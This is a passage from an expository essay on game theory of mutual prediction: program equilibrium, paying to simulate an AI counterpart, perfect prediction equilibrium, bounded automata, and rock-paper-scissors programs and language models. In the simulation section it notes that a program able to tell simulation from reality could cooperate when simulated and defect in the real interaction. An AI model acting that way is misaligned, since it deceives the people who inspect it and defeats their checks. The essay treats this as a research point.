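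Other small changes do break cooperation. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator. But it must search for the additional proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Proving that PrudentBot defects against an unconditional defector requires ruling out that Peano arithmetic proves the false statement that the defector cooperates, and by Gödel's second theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot uses the weaker system for both proofs, it fails to cooperate with a copy of itself. Barasz and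 colleagues also describe a family of FairBot-like programs that rely on increasingly strong assumptions of consistency. Every program of the kind they study that defects against an unconditional defector fails to cooperate with some members of this family.

The more serious objection is practical. Even if the shortest proof had only 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 50, a blind search might go through some 10^1,699 texts. A programmer could supply a proof in advance for the program to check quickly, but somebody would still have to find it. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" when they ask whether their results imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, mainly because their model assumes that agents can exchange source code with perfect reliability.

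### Paying to simulate

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can pay to simulate the other. In one example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting a company's AI manage it. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, she loses her savings and the company gets $150,000. Without simulation, she expects the AI to defect, so she declines and neither side gains anything.

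Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn exactly what it will do. If the company expected her to simulate every time, it would always cooperate, and she would do better to save the money and trust blindly. If she always trusted blindly, the company would defect. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues calculate, both sides randomize.

- The company defects with probability 7%. Blind trust then costs Alice 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 on average, the same as simulating.
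- Alice trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and otherwise simulates. Defecting then brings the company $150,000/6 = $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. If simulation becomes cheaper, Alice does not simulate more often, because her 5/6 probability depends only on the company's payoffs. The company defects less often instead, and at $1,000 per simulation it would defect 1% of the time.

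This improvement is fairly general. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalized trust game as one in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium if the simulated player could visibly commit to its best fixed move. They prove that in all such games, except some with ties, simulation adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game, if simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. But the bad outcome here remains possible, in which the company defects with high probability and Alice walks out without simulating.

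Simulation can also destroy cooperation. Suppose two partners earn 100 each from a joint project, and the first protects the money with a random four-letter password. The second would never risk guessing it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to prison. But if the second could easily simulate the first's choice of password, the second could steal the money, so the first would refuse the project.

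All of this assumes that Alice simulates the program she will face. The company could give her false code or change the code later. A program that can tell a simulation from the real interaction can also cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real interaction. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to prevent as AI agents grow more capable.

### When only the odds are visible

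Private randomness protects a counterpart that wants to evade prediction, but it can hurt one that wants to be trusted. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) suppose that simulation reveals only the mixed strategy. Bob deploys a robot, and Alice can pay 2 to learn the probability that it will cooperate. The table lists Alice's payoff first. At first, Alice cannot choose partial trust.

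| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

If the robot cooperates with probability *p*, full trust is worth 120*p* − 100 to Alice. Bob reasons that once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot for which this value is at least 0, so he has no reason to submit one that cooperates more than 100/120, or about 83.3%, of the time. Trusting a robot that cooperates at that rate earns Alice 0 on average, which doesn't cover the simulation's cost of 2, so she never simulates. Walking out is again the only equilibrium. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues extend this result to every game in which the simulated player sees the other's move before choosing its own.

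Partial trust gives Alice a better alternative, so Bob must submit a more cooperative robot to win her full trust. Partial trust is worth 35*p* − 25 to her and full trust 120*p* − 100, so she prefers full trust only if *p* is at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. At that probability she averages about 5.9, which is enough to make a simulation worthwhile. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time, but in 8% of cases he submits one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes partially trusts it without simulating. By the table's payoffs, she averages about 3.4 after costs and Bob about 17.2.

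The weaker kind of simulation is better for the partners with the password, because it would reveal that the password is random without revealing the password itself.

### A theory in which prediction always succeeds

A player who uses simulation or proof has to produce the prediction. Ghislain Fourny, Stéphane Reiche and Jean-Pierre Dupuy instead assume that players predict each other perfectly, and ask which outcomes are consistent with that assumption. They published their solution, the perfect prediction equilibrium, in 2014.

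In the trust game without partial trust, Alice moves first and Bob responds. In ordinary game theory, Alice reasons backward that Bob would defect if trusted, so she walks out. Under perfect prediction, she would foresee any defection and walk out, leaving Bob with nothing to decide. Trust followed by defection therefore contradicts the assumption of perfect prediction. Bob can be trusted only if he cooperates, so Alice trusts him and both get 20.

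The theory covers finite games in which players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy prove that in every such game exactly one outcome survives, and that no other outcome is better for every player. Fourny later extended the approach to simultaneous moves, where a solution may not exist. Neither theory covers matching pennies, because each player gets the same payoff from two different outcomes.

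A critic will object that once Alice has trusted Bob, he can take the 100, since his defection cannot change what she has already done. Fourny and his coauthors reply that she would have acted differently if he had been going to defect, and they stipulate that the players reason this way. That stipulation gives Alice no method for predicting anyone. But for a program whose text she has analyzed, the reply is correct, because the same text produced both her forecast and the program's choice.

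### When the weaker player dictates terms

A counterpart that gains from being predictable may also gain from being limited, as Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet showed in a 1989 paper subtitled "The Tyranny of the Weak". In their repeated game, one player has unlimited abilities and the other must use a finite automaton in which every state is reachable from every other. The stronger player can therefore experiment without permanent damage. It identifies the automaton and then plays the best reply forever, and no other strategy does better in the long run against any such automaton.

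The weaker player can take advantage of this. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, its automaton can alternate between cooperating and defecting as long as the other player cooperates. If the other player defects, the automaton defects until the other player has cooperated three times in a row, and then starts again. This strategy takes five states.

- A player who always cooperates against it averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5.
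- A player who defects whenever the automaton cooperates, and then cooperates three times to appease it, averages 5/4 = 1.25.
- A player who always defects averages 1.

The stronger player's best reply is to cooperate throughout. It gets 1.5 and the five-state automaton gets 4, although both could have had 3.

In zero-sum games the advantage disappears. Gilboa and Samet prove that the stronger player can limit any such automaton to the payoff that a fixed move would guarantee it. In matching pennies, this means the automaton loses every round in the long run.

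The stronger player is vulnerable only because the automaton's designer expects that player to accept any terms that beat the alternatives. If the designer expected the stronger player to defect forever against an automaton like this one, the automaton would earn the designer 1 instead of 4, and the designer would do better to offer steady cooperation. The refusal has to be credible, however, and a player who meets an automaton already in operation would lose by refusing.

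An ability can be harmful even if the player who has it is free not to use it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which one player chooses a row and can simulate the other, who chooses a column. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with left whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses down and gets 2. If the column player knows that the row player will simulate it and choose the best reply, it chooses right, and the row player replies with up and gets only 1. Free simulation adds this worse equilibrium, and if someone paid the row player to simulate, it would be the only one left.

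In 2010, the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a thought experiment in which an agent is more powerful than its predictor. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made known in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. In Drescher's version, the predictor understands how the agent makes decisions but is too weak to simulate it, while the agent can simulate the predictor completely.

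The agent runs the simulation and learns what the predictor has done. Whatever the result, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work this out without simulating anything, and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. An agent that could not simulate the predictor, and that treated the prediction as depending on its own choice, might have taken one box and received $1 million.

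One objection is that the agent loses because it always makes the best reply to what it has learned, not because of its computing power. Before simulating, it could commit to taking only the closed box whatever it finds. If the predictor can recognize this commitment, the agent gets the million. But the agent then has to choose its policy before it has done all the thinking it could, and decision theorists have no agreed rule for how much it should compute first. The predictor also has no reason to fill the box if it cannot tell a real commitment from a pretended one.

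## What happens when both sides improve

A theorem about a predictor and a counterpart of fixed sizes does not settle whether prediction improves when both become more capable. One view, convergence, is that more capable agents predict their peers better because they make fewer careless errors and model other minds better. The opposing view, persistent opacity, is that they predict no better because what they must predict grows along with them.

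Let *a*(*p*, *c*) be the accuracy with which a predictor of capability *p* forecasts the moves of a counterpart of capability *c*. The convergence view is that *a*(*x*, *x*) rises with *x*, and the persistent opacity view is that it stays level or falls. Raising *p* alone should raise accuracy, and raising *c* alone will often lower it. The dispute is over which effect is larger when *p* and *c* rise together, so an experiment that improves only the predictor cannot settle it.

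The gap between the two sides has to stay fixed as both improve, and its size depends on the unit used to measure it. If an automaton always has a hundred times as many states as its counterpart, the ratio stays fixed, but as both grow, the automaton falls further below the number of states it needs for full prediction, which rises exponentially. Equals avoid this problem because they are equal in any unit. Only accuracy beyond what equilibrium play allows should count, since someone who guesses that Holmes will get off at Canterbury is right 60% of the time without any insight into him.

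### Why the score between equals reveals so little

In a symmetric zero-sum game, two equally capable players break even on average however well or badly they predict each other, so their winnings don't measure how accurate their predictions are.

Even accuracy has a ceiling if the players act on their forecasts. In matching pennies, the predictor wins if the two coins match and the evader wins if they differ. Suppose each player forecasts the other's coin and shows the side that would win if the forecast were right. If the coins match, the predictor's forecast was right and the evader's was wrong, and if they differ, the reverse is true. Exactly one forecast is right in every round, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. Equally skilled players who take turns in the two roles will each be right half the time, whether they are beginners or experts.

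Rock-paper-scissors leaves a little more room for both players to improve. If each player forecasts the other's move and plays what beats it, the winner of a round has forecast correctly and the loser has not. In a tie, both were wrong. Their accuracies therefore add up to the share of rounds that are not ties. Players who guess at random are each right one-third of the time, and two equally accurate players can each be right at most half the time.

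In such games, convergence is impossible for players who act on single best guesses. It could still occur when players forecast probabilities, since each can correctly expect the other to choose between two moves with equal probability. It could also occur for an observer who is as capable as the players but doesn't take part, or in games where a correct forecast gives the counterpart no reason to change its move.

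### The Red Queen race

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Biologists use the Red Queen's name when species must keep evolving just to hold their own against each other. *The evolution of rationality and the Red Queen* (Robson, 2003) presents a model in which strategic ability might evolve this way.

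In this zero-sum game, one player stays for many rounds and knows the state of the world, which determines the payoffs. It faces a series of short-lived opponents who can only infer the state from the player's recent moves. Strategies are noisy, and each depends on a limited number of past rounds, so ability in this model means length of memory.

The informed player has to decide how much of its knowledge to use, because acting on that knowledge reveals it to the other player. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analyzed games with this difficulty, such as the one below. The two states are equally likely, and the table lists the informed player's payoffs.

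| | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B | Opponent chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player shows heads | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State 1, player shows tails | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State 2, player shows heads | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State 2, player shows tails | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Against opponents with no memory, the player can show heads in state 1 and tails in state 2 and average 2 whatever they choose. Opponents with memory soon learn the state from the player's choices, then choose B in state 1 and A in state 2, which holds the player to 0. If the player ignores its knowledge of the state altogether, opponents choose C and the player again averages 0.

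The player does better by revealing only part of its information. In state 1 it chooses once, at random, to show heads in every round with probability 3/4 or tails in every round with probability 1/4. In state 2 it swaps these probabilities. Opponents who see heads every time can conclude only that state 1 has probability 3/4. With their three choices they then lose 3, 1 and 1 on average, so the player secures 1 per round however long they watch.

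Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, explains that the Red Queen effect arises when partial revelation of this kind is best for the informed player. The uninformed players can then gain at least some fixed amount by remembering more, starting from any equilibrium in which everyone has the same recall. In the 2003 paper's more precise version of the result, a large enough increase in recall brings an advantage that does not shrink as the original recall grows.

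A simplified calculation, which is not part of Robson's proof, shows how this is possible. Suppose the informed player shows heads 55% of the time in state 1 and 45% in state 2. An opponent who remembers ten rounds and guesses the state from whichever side came up more often is right 62% of the time, and one who remembers 100 rounds is right 84% of the time. Once all opponents remember 100 rounds, the player can change the frequencies to about 51.6% and 48.4%, which lowers their accuracy to 62%. A newcomer who remembers 1,000 rounds is then right 84% of the time. Remembering ten times as many rounds as the other opponents still gives the same advantage, even though the others are no more accurate than when they remembered ten rounds.

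The model produces this persistent opacity without Ben-Porath's and Lehrer's assumption that players randomize only before play begins. Memory is valuable even if the players randomize during play, because one side has a secret.

The model is weaker as an account of two equals who predict each other, because only one side has anything to hide. Each opponent plays too briefly to care what it reveals. A player gains the advantage only if its recall is *sufficiently* greater, so a species whose memory lengthens by one round at a time may not benefit from the first increases. Robson also proves what a player would gain by departing from an equilibrium, but that doesn't show that a population would keep evolving greater recall. Recall measures how far back a player looks, not how well it reasons about what it sees. And the advantage drives a race only while it outweighs the burden of extra memory,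 which may keep growing. People typically reason only a step or two ahead, even in simple games where another step would take little effort, so a race that never slows is hard to reconcile with how they play.

Other models of evolving players suggest that the race can stall. In Burridge's (2015) *Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper*, members of a group estimate their opponents' behavior from their last *m* interactions. Players with longer memories do better if the payoffs are somewhat asymmetric and the group's behavior is stable. But once the share of such players passes a critical level, the group begins to cycle through the moves. The advantage of a longer memory then disappears, presumably because a long record is less useful for predicting a group that keeps changing its habits.

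Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smartn Players*, found no general support for the idea that players who reason more deeply survive better than those who reason less deeply. Reasoning further gives a player no advantage against a counterpart that already plays the right move out of habit. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), digital predators and prey did evolve more intelligent strategies together, but by moving from one kind of behavior to another rather than through the steady escalation usually associated with an arms race.

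### Two machines at Bell Labs

In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a relay machine that played matching pennies against his colleagues. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* describes the machine and also discusses its play against other machines. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or 53%, though they could have held it to about 50% by tossing coins.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes a 1953 memo in which he wrote that it was closer to Poe's method of play than to von Neumann's. The machine distinguishes eight situations, according to whether the person won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they switched sides in between. For each situation, it records whether the person switched or stayed the last two times it arose. If they did the same thing both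 times, it predicts that they will do it again. Otherwise it chooses at random.

Anyone who knows this rule can exploit it. Suppose the person has stayed twice in some situation. The machine predicts that they will stay again, so they switch and win. Its memory of that situation is now mixed, so the next time it guesses at random and the person has an even chance of winning. If they switch again, the machine predicts another switch, and they win by staying. A person who keeps track of all eight memories can alternate between certain wins and even chances this way, and so win three rounds out of four on average.

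The two inventors' colleagues argued about which machine was better, and eventually connected them through a third machine that kept score. Shannon's machine, which was smaller and needed less evidence before it acted on a pattern, won about 55% of the rounds. That advantage is too small to show that either machine could reliably predict the other, but the smaller machine's win is a reason not to treat size as a measure of capability. The match compared two fixed designs. To test convergence, the engineers would have had to improve both machines by the same amount and then repeat the match.

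### Programs that guess in layers

The computer scientist Darse Billings organized two rock-paper-scissors programming competitions around 2000. Each match had 1,000 rounds, and a program could see all the earlier moves in the match but not the name of its opponent. Some entrants were deliberately weak, such as one that always played rock, so a program that chose at random would break even and finish in the middle.

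Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first competition. According to Boing Boing (2002), it won all 25 of the open tournaments and came first in all six sets of 25 among the best programs. It starts with simple forecasts, such as the opponent's most frequent move or the move that followed the last similar stretch of play. It then derives six possible replies from each forecasting method.

1. It predicts the opponent's next move and plays what beats it.
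2. It applies the same method to its own past moves, assumes that the opponent will beat the result, and plays what beats that.
3. It assumes that the opponent is reasoning as in step 2, and plays what beats the opponent's resulting move.

Steps 4 to 6 continue in the same way. A seventh step would bring back the reply from step 1, because the game has only three moves and there are only two records to start from, so six steps cover every depth of reasoning. Iocaine Powder tracks how each reply would have scored so far and plays the most successful one, so it does not have to decide in advance how deeply its opponent reasons.

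Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg won the second competition by adding better methods of searching the record of past moves. Extra layers of guessing cannot help, so a stronger program needs better initial forecasts. But *Rock paper scissors is not solved in practice* points out that programs that search the record for repeated strings of moves are highly exploitable by an opponent that knows their method.

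Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, collected 43 of these programs and played every pair against each other 1,000 times. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so match scores can range from −1,000 to 1,000. The two strongest programs, Greenberg and Iocaine Powder, won hundreds of points from most of the others and averaged 288 and 255 across the collection. They won almost nothing from each other, since no program beat Iocaine Powder by more than about 5 points on average or Greenberg by more than about 4.

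We would expect break-even scores if the programs remained opaque, but such scores are compatible with almost any prediction accuracy up to the ceiling. To measure predictability more directly, Lanctot and colleagues trained a separate neural network to predict each program's next move. Random guesses would be right a third of the time. For the competition's entrants, the networks were right between 48% and 94% of the time, so even the least predictable entrant was well above the level of predictability expected from random play.

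The networks only observed the matches, so their forecasts did not change the moves. But the figures average over all opponents, including weak ones. Against an opponent who always plays rock, a strong program wins by playing paper nearly every time, which makes it easy to predict. The averages therefore overstate how predictable strong programs are to each other. A program that always chooses at random avoids becoming predictable in this way, but its average score is about 0.

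In another test, the researchers trained a single network on 30 of the programs and had it forecast the other 13 as well.

| | Familiar opponent | Unfamiliar opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a familiar program | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| Forecasting an unfamiliar program | 57.8% | 55.7% |

Accuracy fell by more than 11 percentage points when the network had not been trained on the program it was predicting, but by only about two when the program's opponent was new. The 55.7% accuracy on unfamiliar programs is still far above chance, so programs by different authors evidently share some patterns. But a large part of the networks' success came from training on the particular program.

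### Learners that train against their equals

Lanctot and colleagues also trained pairs of learning programs of the same type against each other, which comes closer to improving both sides together. One type, Q-learning, keeps a table of how well each move has worked after each sequence of recent rounds. The researchers varied the number of rounds in these sequences and then tested the trained learners against the 43 programs.

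| Rounds of recall, both learners | Average score against the 43 programs | Average loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −531 | 995 |
| 3 | −281 | 911 |
| 5 | −90 | 406 |
| 10 | −1 | 9 |

When both sides could recall more rounds, the learners became much harder to exploit. With a recall of ten rounds, they did about as well as a player that chooses uniformly at random, which also lost about 9 to its worst opponent in these tests. A newer method that used recurrent neural networks had almost the same results, with an average score of 16 and a worst loss of 9.

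The Q-learners' apparent randomness is doubtful evidence that equals who improve together become unpredictable to each other. The learners may have looked random because they had learned very little. Ten rounds of play can occur in 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different ways, and the learners trained for at most about a billion rounds, so they could not have encountered most of these situations even once.

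Another result also suggests that learners gain little predictive skill from playing their equals. When the researchers trained a similar neural-network learner against both the 43 programs and another learner like itself, its average score rose to 258, a little above Iocaine Powder's, and its worst loss stayed at 11. Playing the other learner seems to have kept it from becoming exploitable, while the programs gave it regularities to exploit. Its combined score was still lower than those of Iocaine Powder and Greenberg, which were more than 20 years old.

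### Language models of increasing size

The same benchmark includes four language models from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, with between 400 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). None was trained specifically for the game. Each prompt listed the moves so far, and the model predicted which of the three moves its opponent was most likely to play next. The program then played the move that beats the predicted one.

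Grouping the published scores by opponent strength shows what the larger models did better. The ten strongest programs here are those with the best combined score for winning and not being exploitable.

| Model size | Average score against the ten strongest programs | Average score against the other 33 | Average loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | −150 | 189 | 323 |
| 1 billion | −53 | 247 | 175 |
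| 7 billion | −50 | 274 | 165 |
| 70 billion | −8 | 264 | 46 |

As the models grew from 400 million to 7 billion parameters, they improved against both the weaker programs and the strongest ones. The last tenfold increase in size brought no further gain against the weaker programs but nearly closed the gap with the strongest. The largest model ranked fourth overall. Against its two neighbors in the ranking, it scored −20 and about 10, both close to break-even.

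A model can lose by less to a strong program because it predicts the program better or because the program predicts it worse, and the scores do not distinguish the two. Since the model's rule is deterministic, a strong program could in principle have learned to beat it every time. Iocaine Powder partly did this with the smallest model, beating it by 323, but it beat the largest by only 29. At least some of that improvement probably came from the larger model being harder to predict.

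The models improved across this series, but their opponents were the same 43 programs throughout, so the scores don't show what would happen if the opponents had improved as much. Chinchilla also dates from 2022, and later models are far more capable, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. How the scores change with model size is more informative.

If the largest model played a copy of itself under the same rule, and both saw the record in the same format, they would make the same forecast and therefore the same move. For example, if each expected rock, both would play paper. Every round would be a tie, and forecast accuracy would be 0%, worse than guessing, even though predictor and counterpart were identical. If the copies played at random, their accuracy would return to chance. A copy that tried to predict its own actual move, instead of a generic player's, would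 run into the regress of mutual simulation.

### Does each further layer of reasoning help less?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. A player with zero-order theory of mind learns only from what its opponent does. A first-order player also considers what the opponent wants and expects. A second-order player considers what the opponent believes about the player's own beliefs, and so on.

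In 2013, Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij set simulated players of different orders against each other in four competitive games, including rock-paper-scissors and a bidding game. First-order and second-order players clearly beat opponents of lower orders, but third-order players had only a limited further advantage. One possible reason, illustrated by Iocaine Powder's six layers, is that a game with few moves has few distinct replies, so a player who has considered most of them has little left to discover by thinking further. Each additional order also adds another explanation for the same observed moves, so a player needs more rounds to tell which one fits.

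These matches measure the value of being one order ahead. If both players move up an order, the advantage cancels.

Studies of people come closer to raising the ability of both sides. In an experiment that David Gill and Victoria Prowse published in 2016, 780 people took a test of abstract reasoning, then played a guessing game in groups of three for ten rounds. Each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70% of the group's average won. Some groups contained only high scorers, some only low scorers, and others a mixture. The players knew how their own and the others' scores compared.

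People with higher scores chose numbers closer to equilibrium, reached it more often and earned more. Gill and Prowse estimated that these people also reasoned at higher levels on average, and that high-scoring groups reasoned at higher levels when their opponents were more able, while low-scoring groups did not.

In this game, players become easier to predict as both sides improve, because misjudging how deeply the other player reasons produces a smaller error. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. If a level-0 player chooses 50 on average, a level-1 player chooses about 35, a level-2 player about 24.5, and each further level multiplies the number by 0.7 (ignoring a player's own effect on the average). Mistaking a level-1 player for a level-2 player produces an error of 10.5, while mistaking level 9 for level 10 produces an error of about 0.6.

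Matching pennies has no such limit, because one more level of reasoning can reverse the move at any depth. Misjudging a tenth-level opponent is as bad an error as misjudging a first-level one. Whether players converge or stay opaque to each other therefore depends partly on the game. More capable players get closer to a single choice, and to each other, if the chain of best replies settles on one, but greater depth on both sides brings them no closer if the chain cycles.

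The same distinction explains an apparent conflict in Robson's work. Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, argue that individuals who can learn what others want have a clear advantage in unfamiliar situations, because they can apply what they learned earlier. In an example from Robson's 2001 article, one player moves first, and the other sees that move and then chooses the outcome it prefers. Someone who knows the second player's preferences can predict its choice in a game that neither has played before. A more capable second player is easier to predict because it makes fewer mistakes in following its preferences. In the Red Queen model, by contrast, the better-informed player has a reason to hide what it knows.

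### When equals have a common origin

Agents may also predict each other well because they are alike. According to Meulemans and colleagues, AI systems may be copies or descendants of the same base model, or they may develop separately and arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. In either case, an agent can use its knowledge of itself to predict the other.

Models could get better at this kind of prediction from one generation to the next without getting better at predicting unfamiliar counterparts. If developers train their models on much the same text, the models may share habits, such as favorite numbers or a preference for the first option in a list. Two such models could then predict each other accurately, yet both might lose to a rival that was trained differently. The rock-paper-scissors networks were less accurate on unfamiliar programs, which shows how much familiarity can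 contribute.

A test of convergence among language models would therefore have to separate the effects of similarity and skill. One could take several generations of models from different developers, pair each model with an equal from its own family and then with one from another, and have a third model of the same strength forecast the moves without playing. If accuracy rose over the generations only within families, that would point to similarity. A rise across families, in games where the players have reason to hide their moves, would be evidence for convergence. The models would also need access to private random numbers, because a model that cannot randomize on its own may be predictable for reasons unrelated to its opponent's ability.
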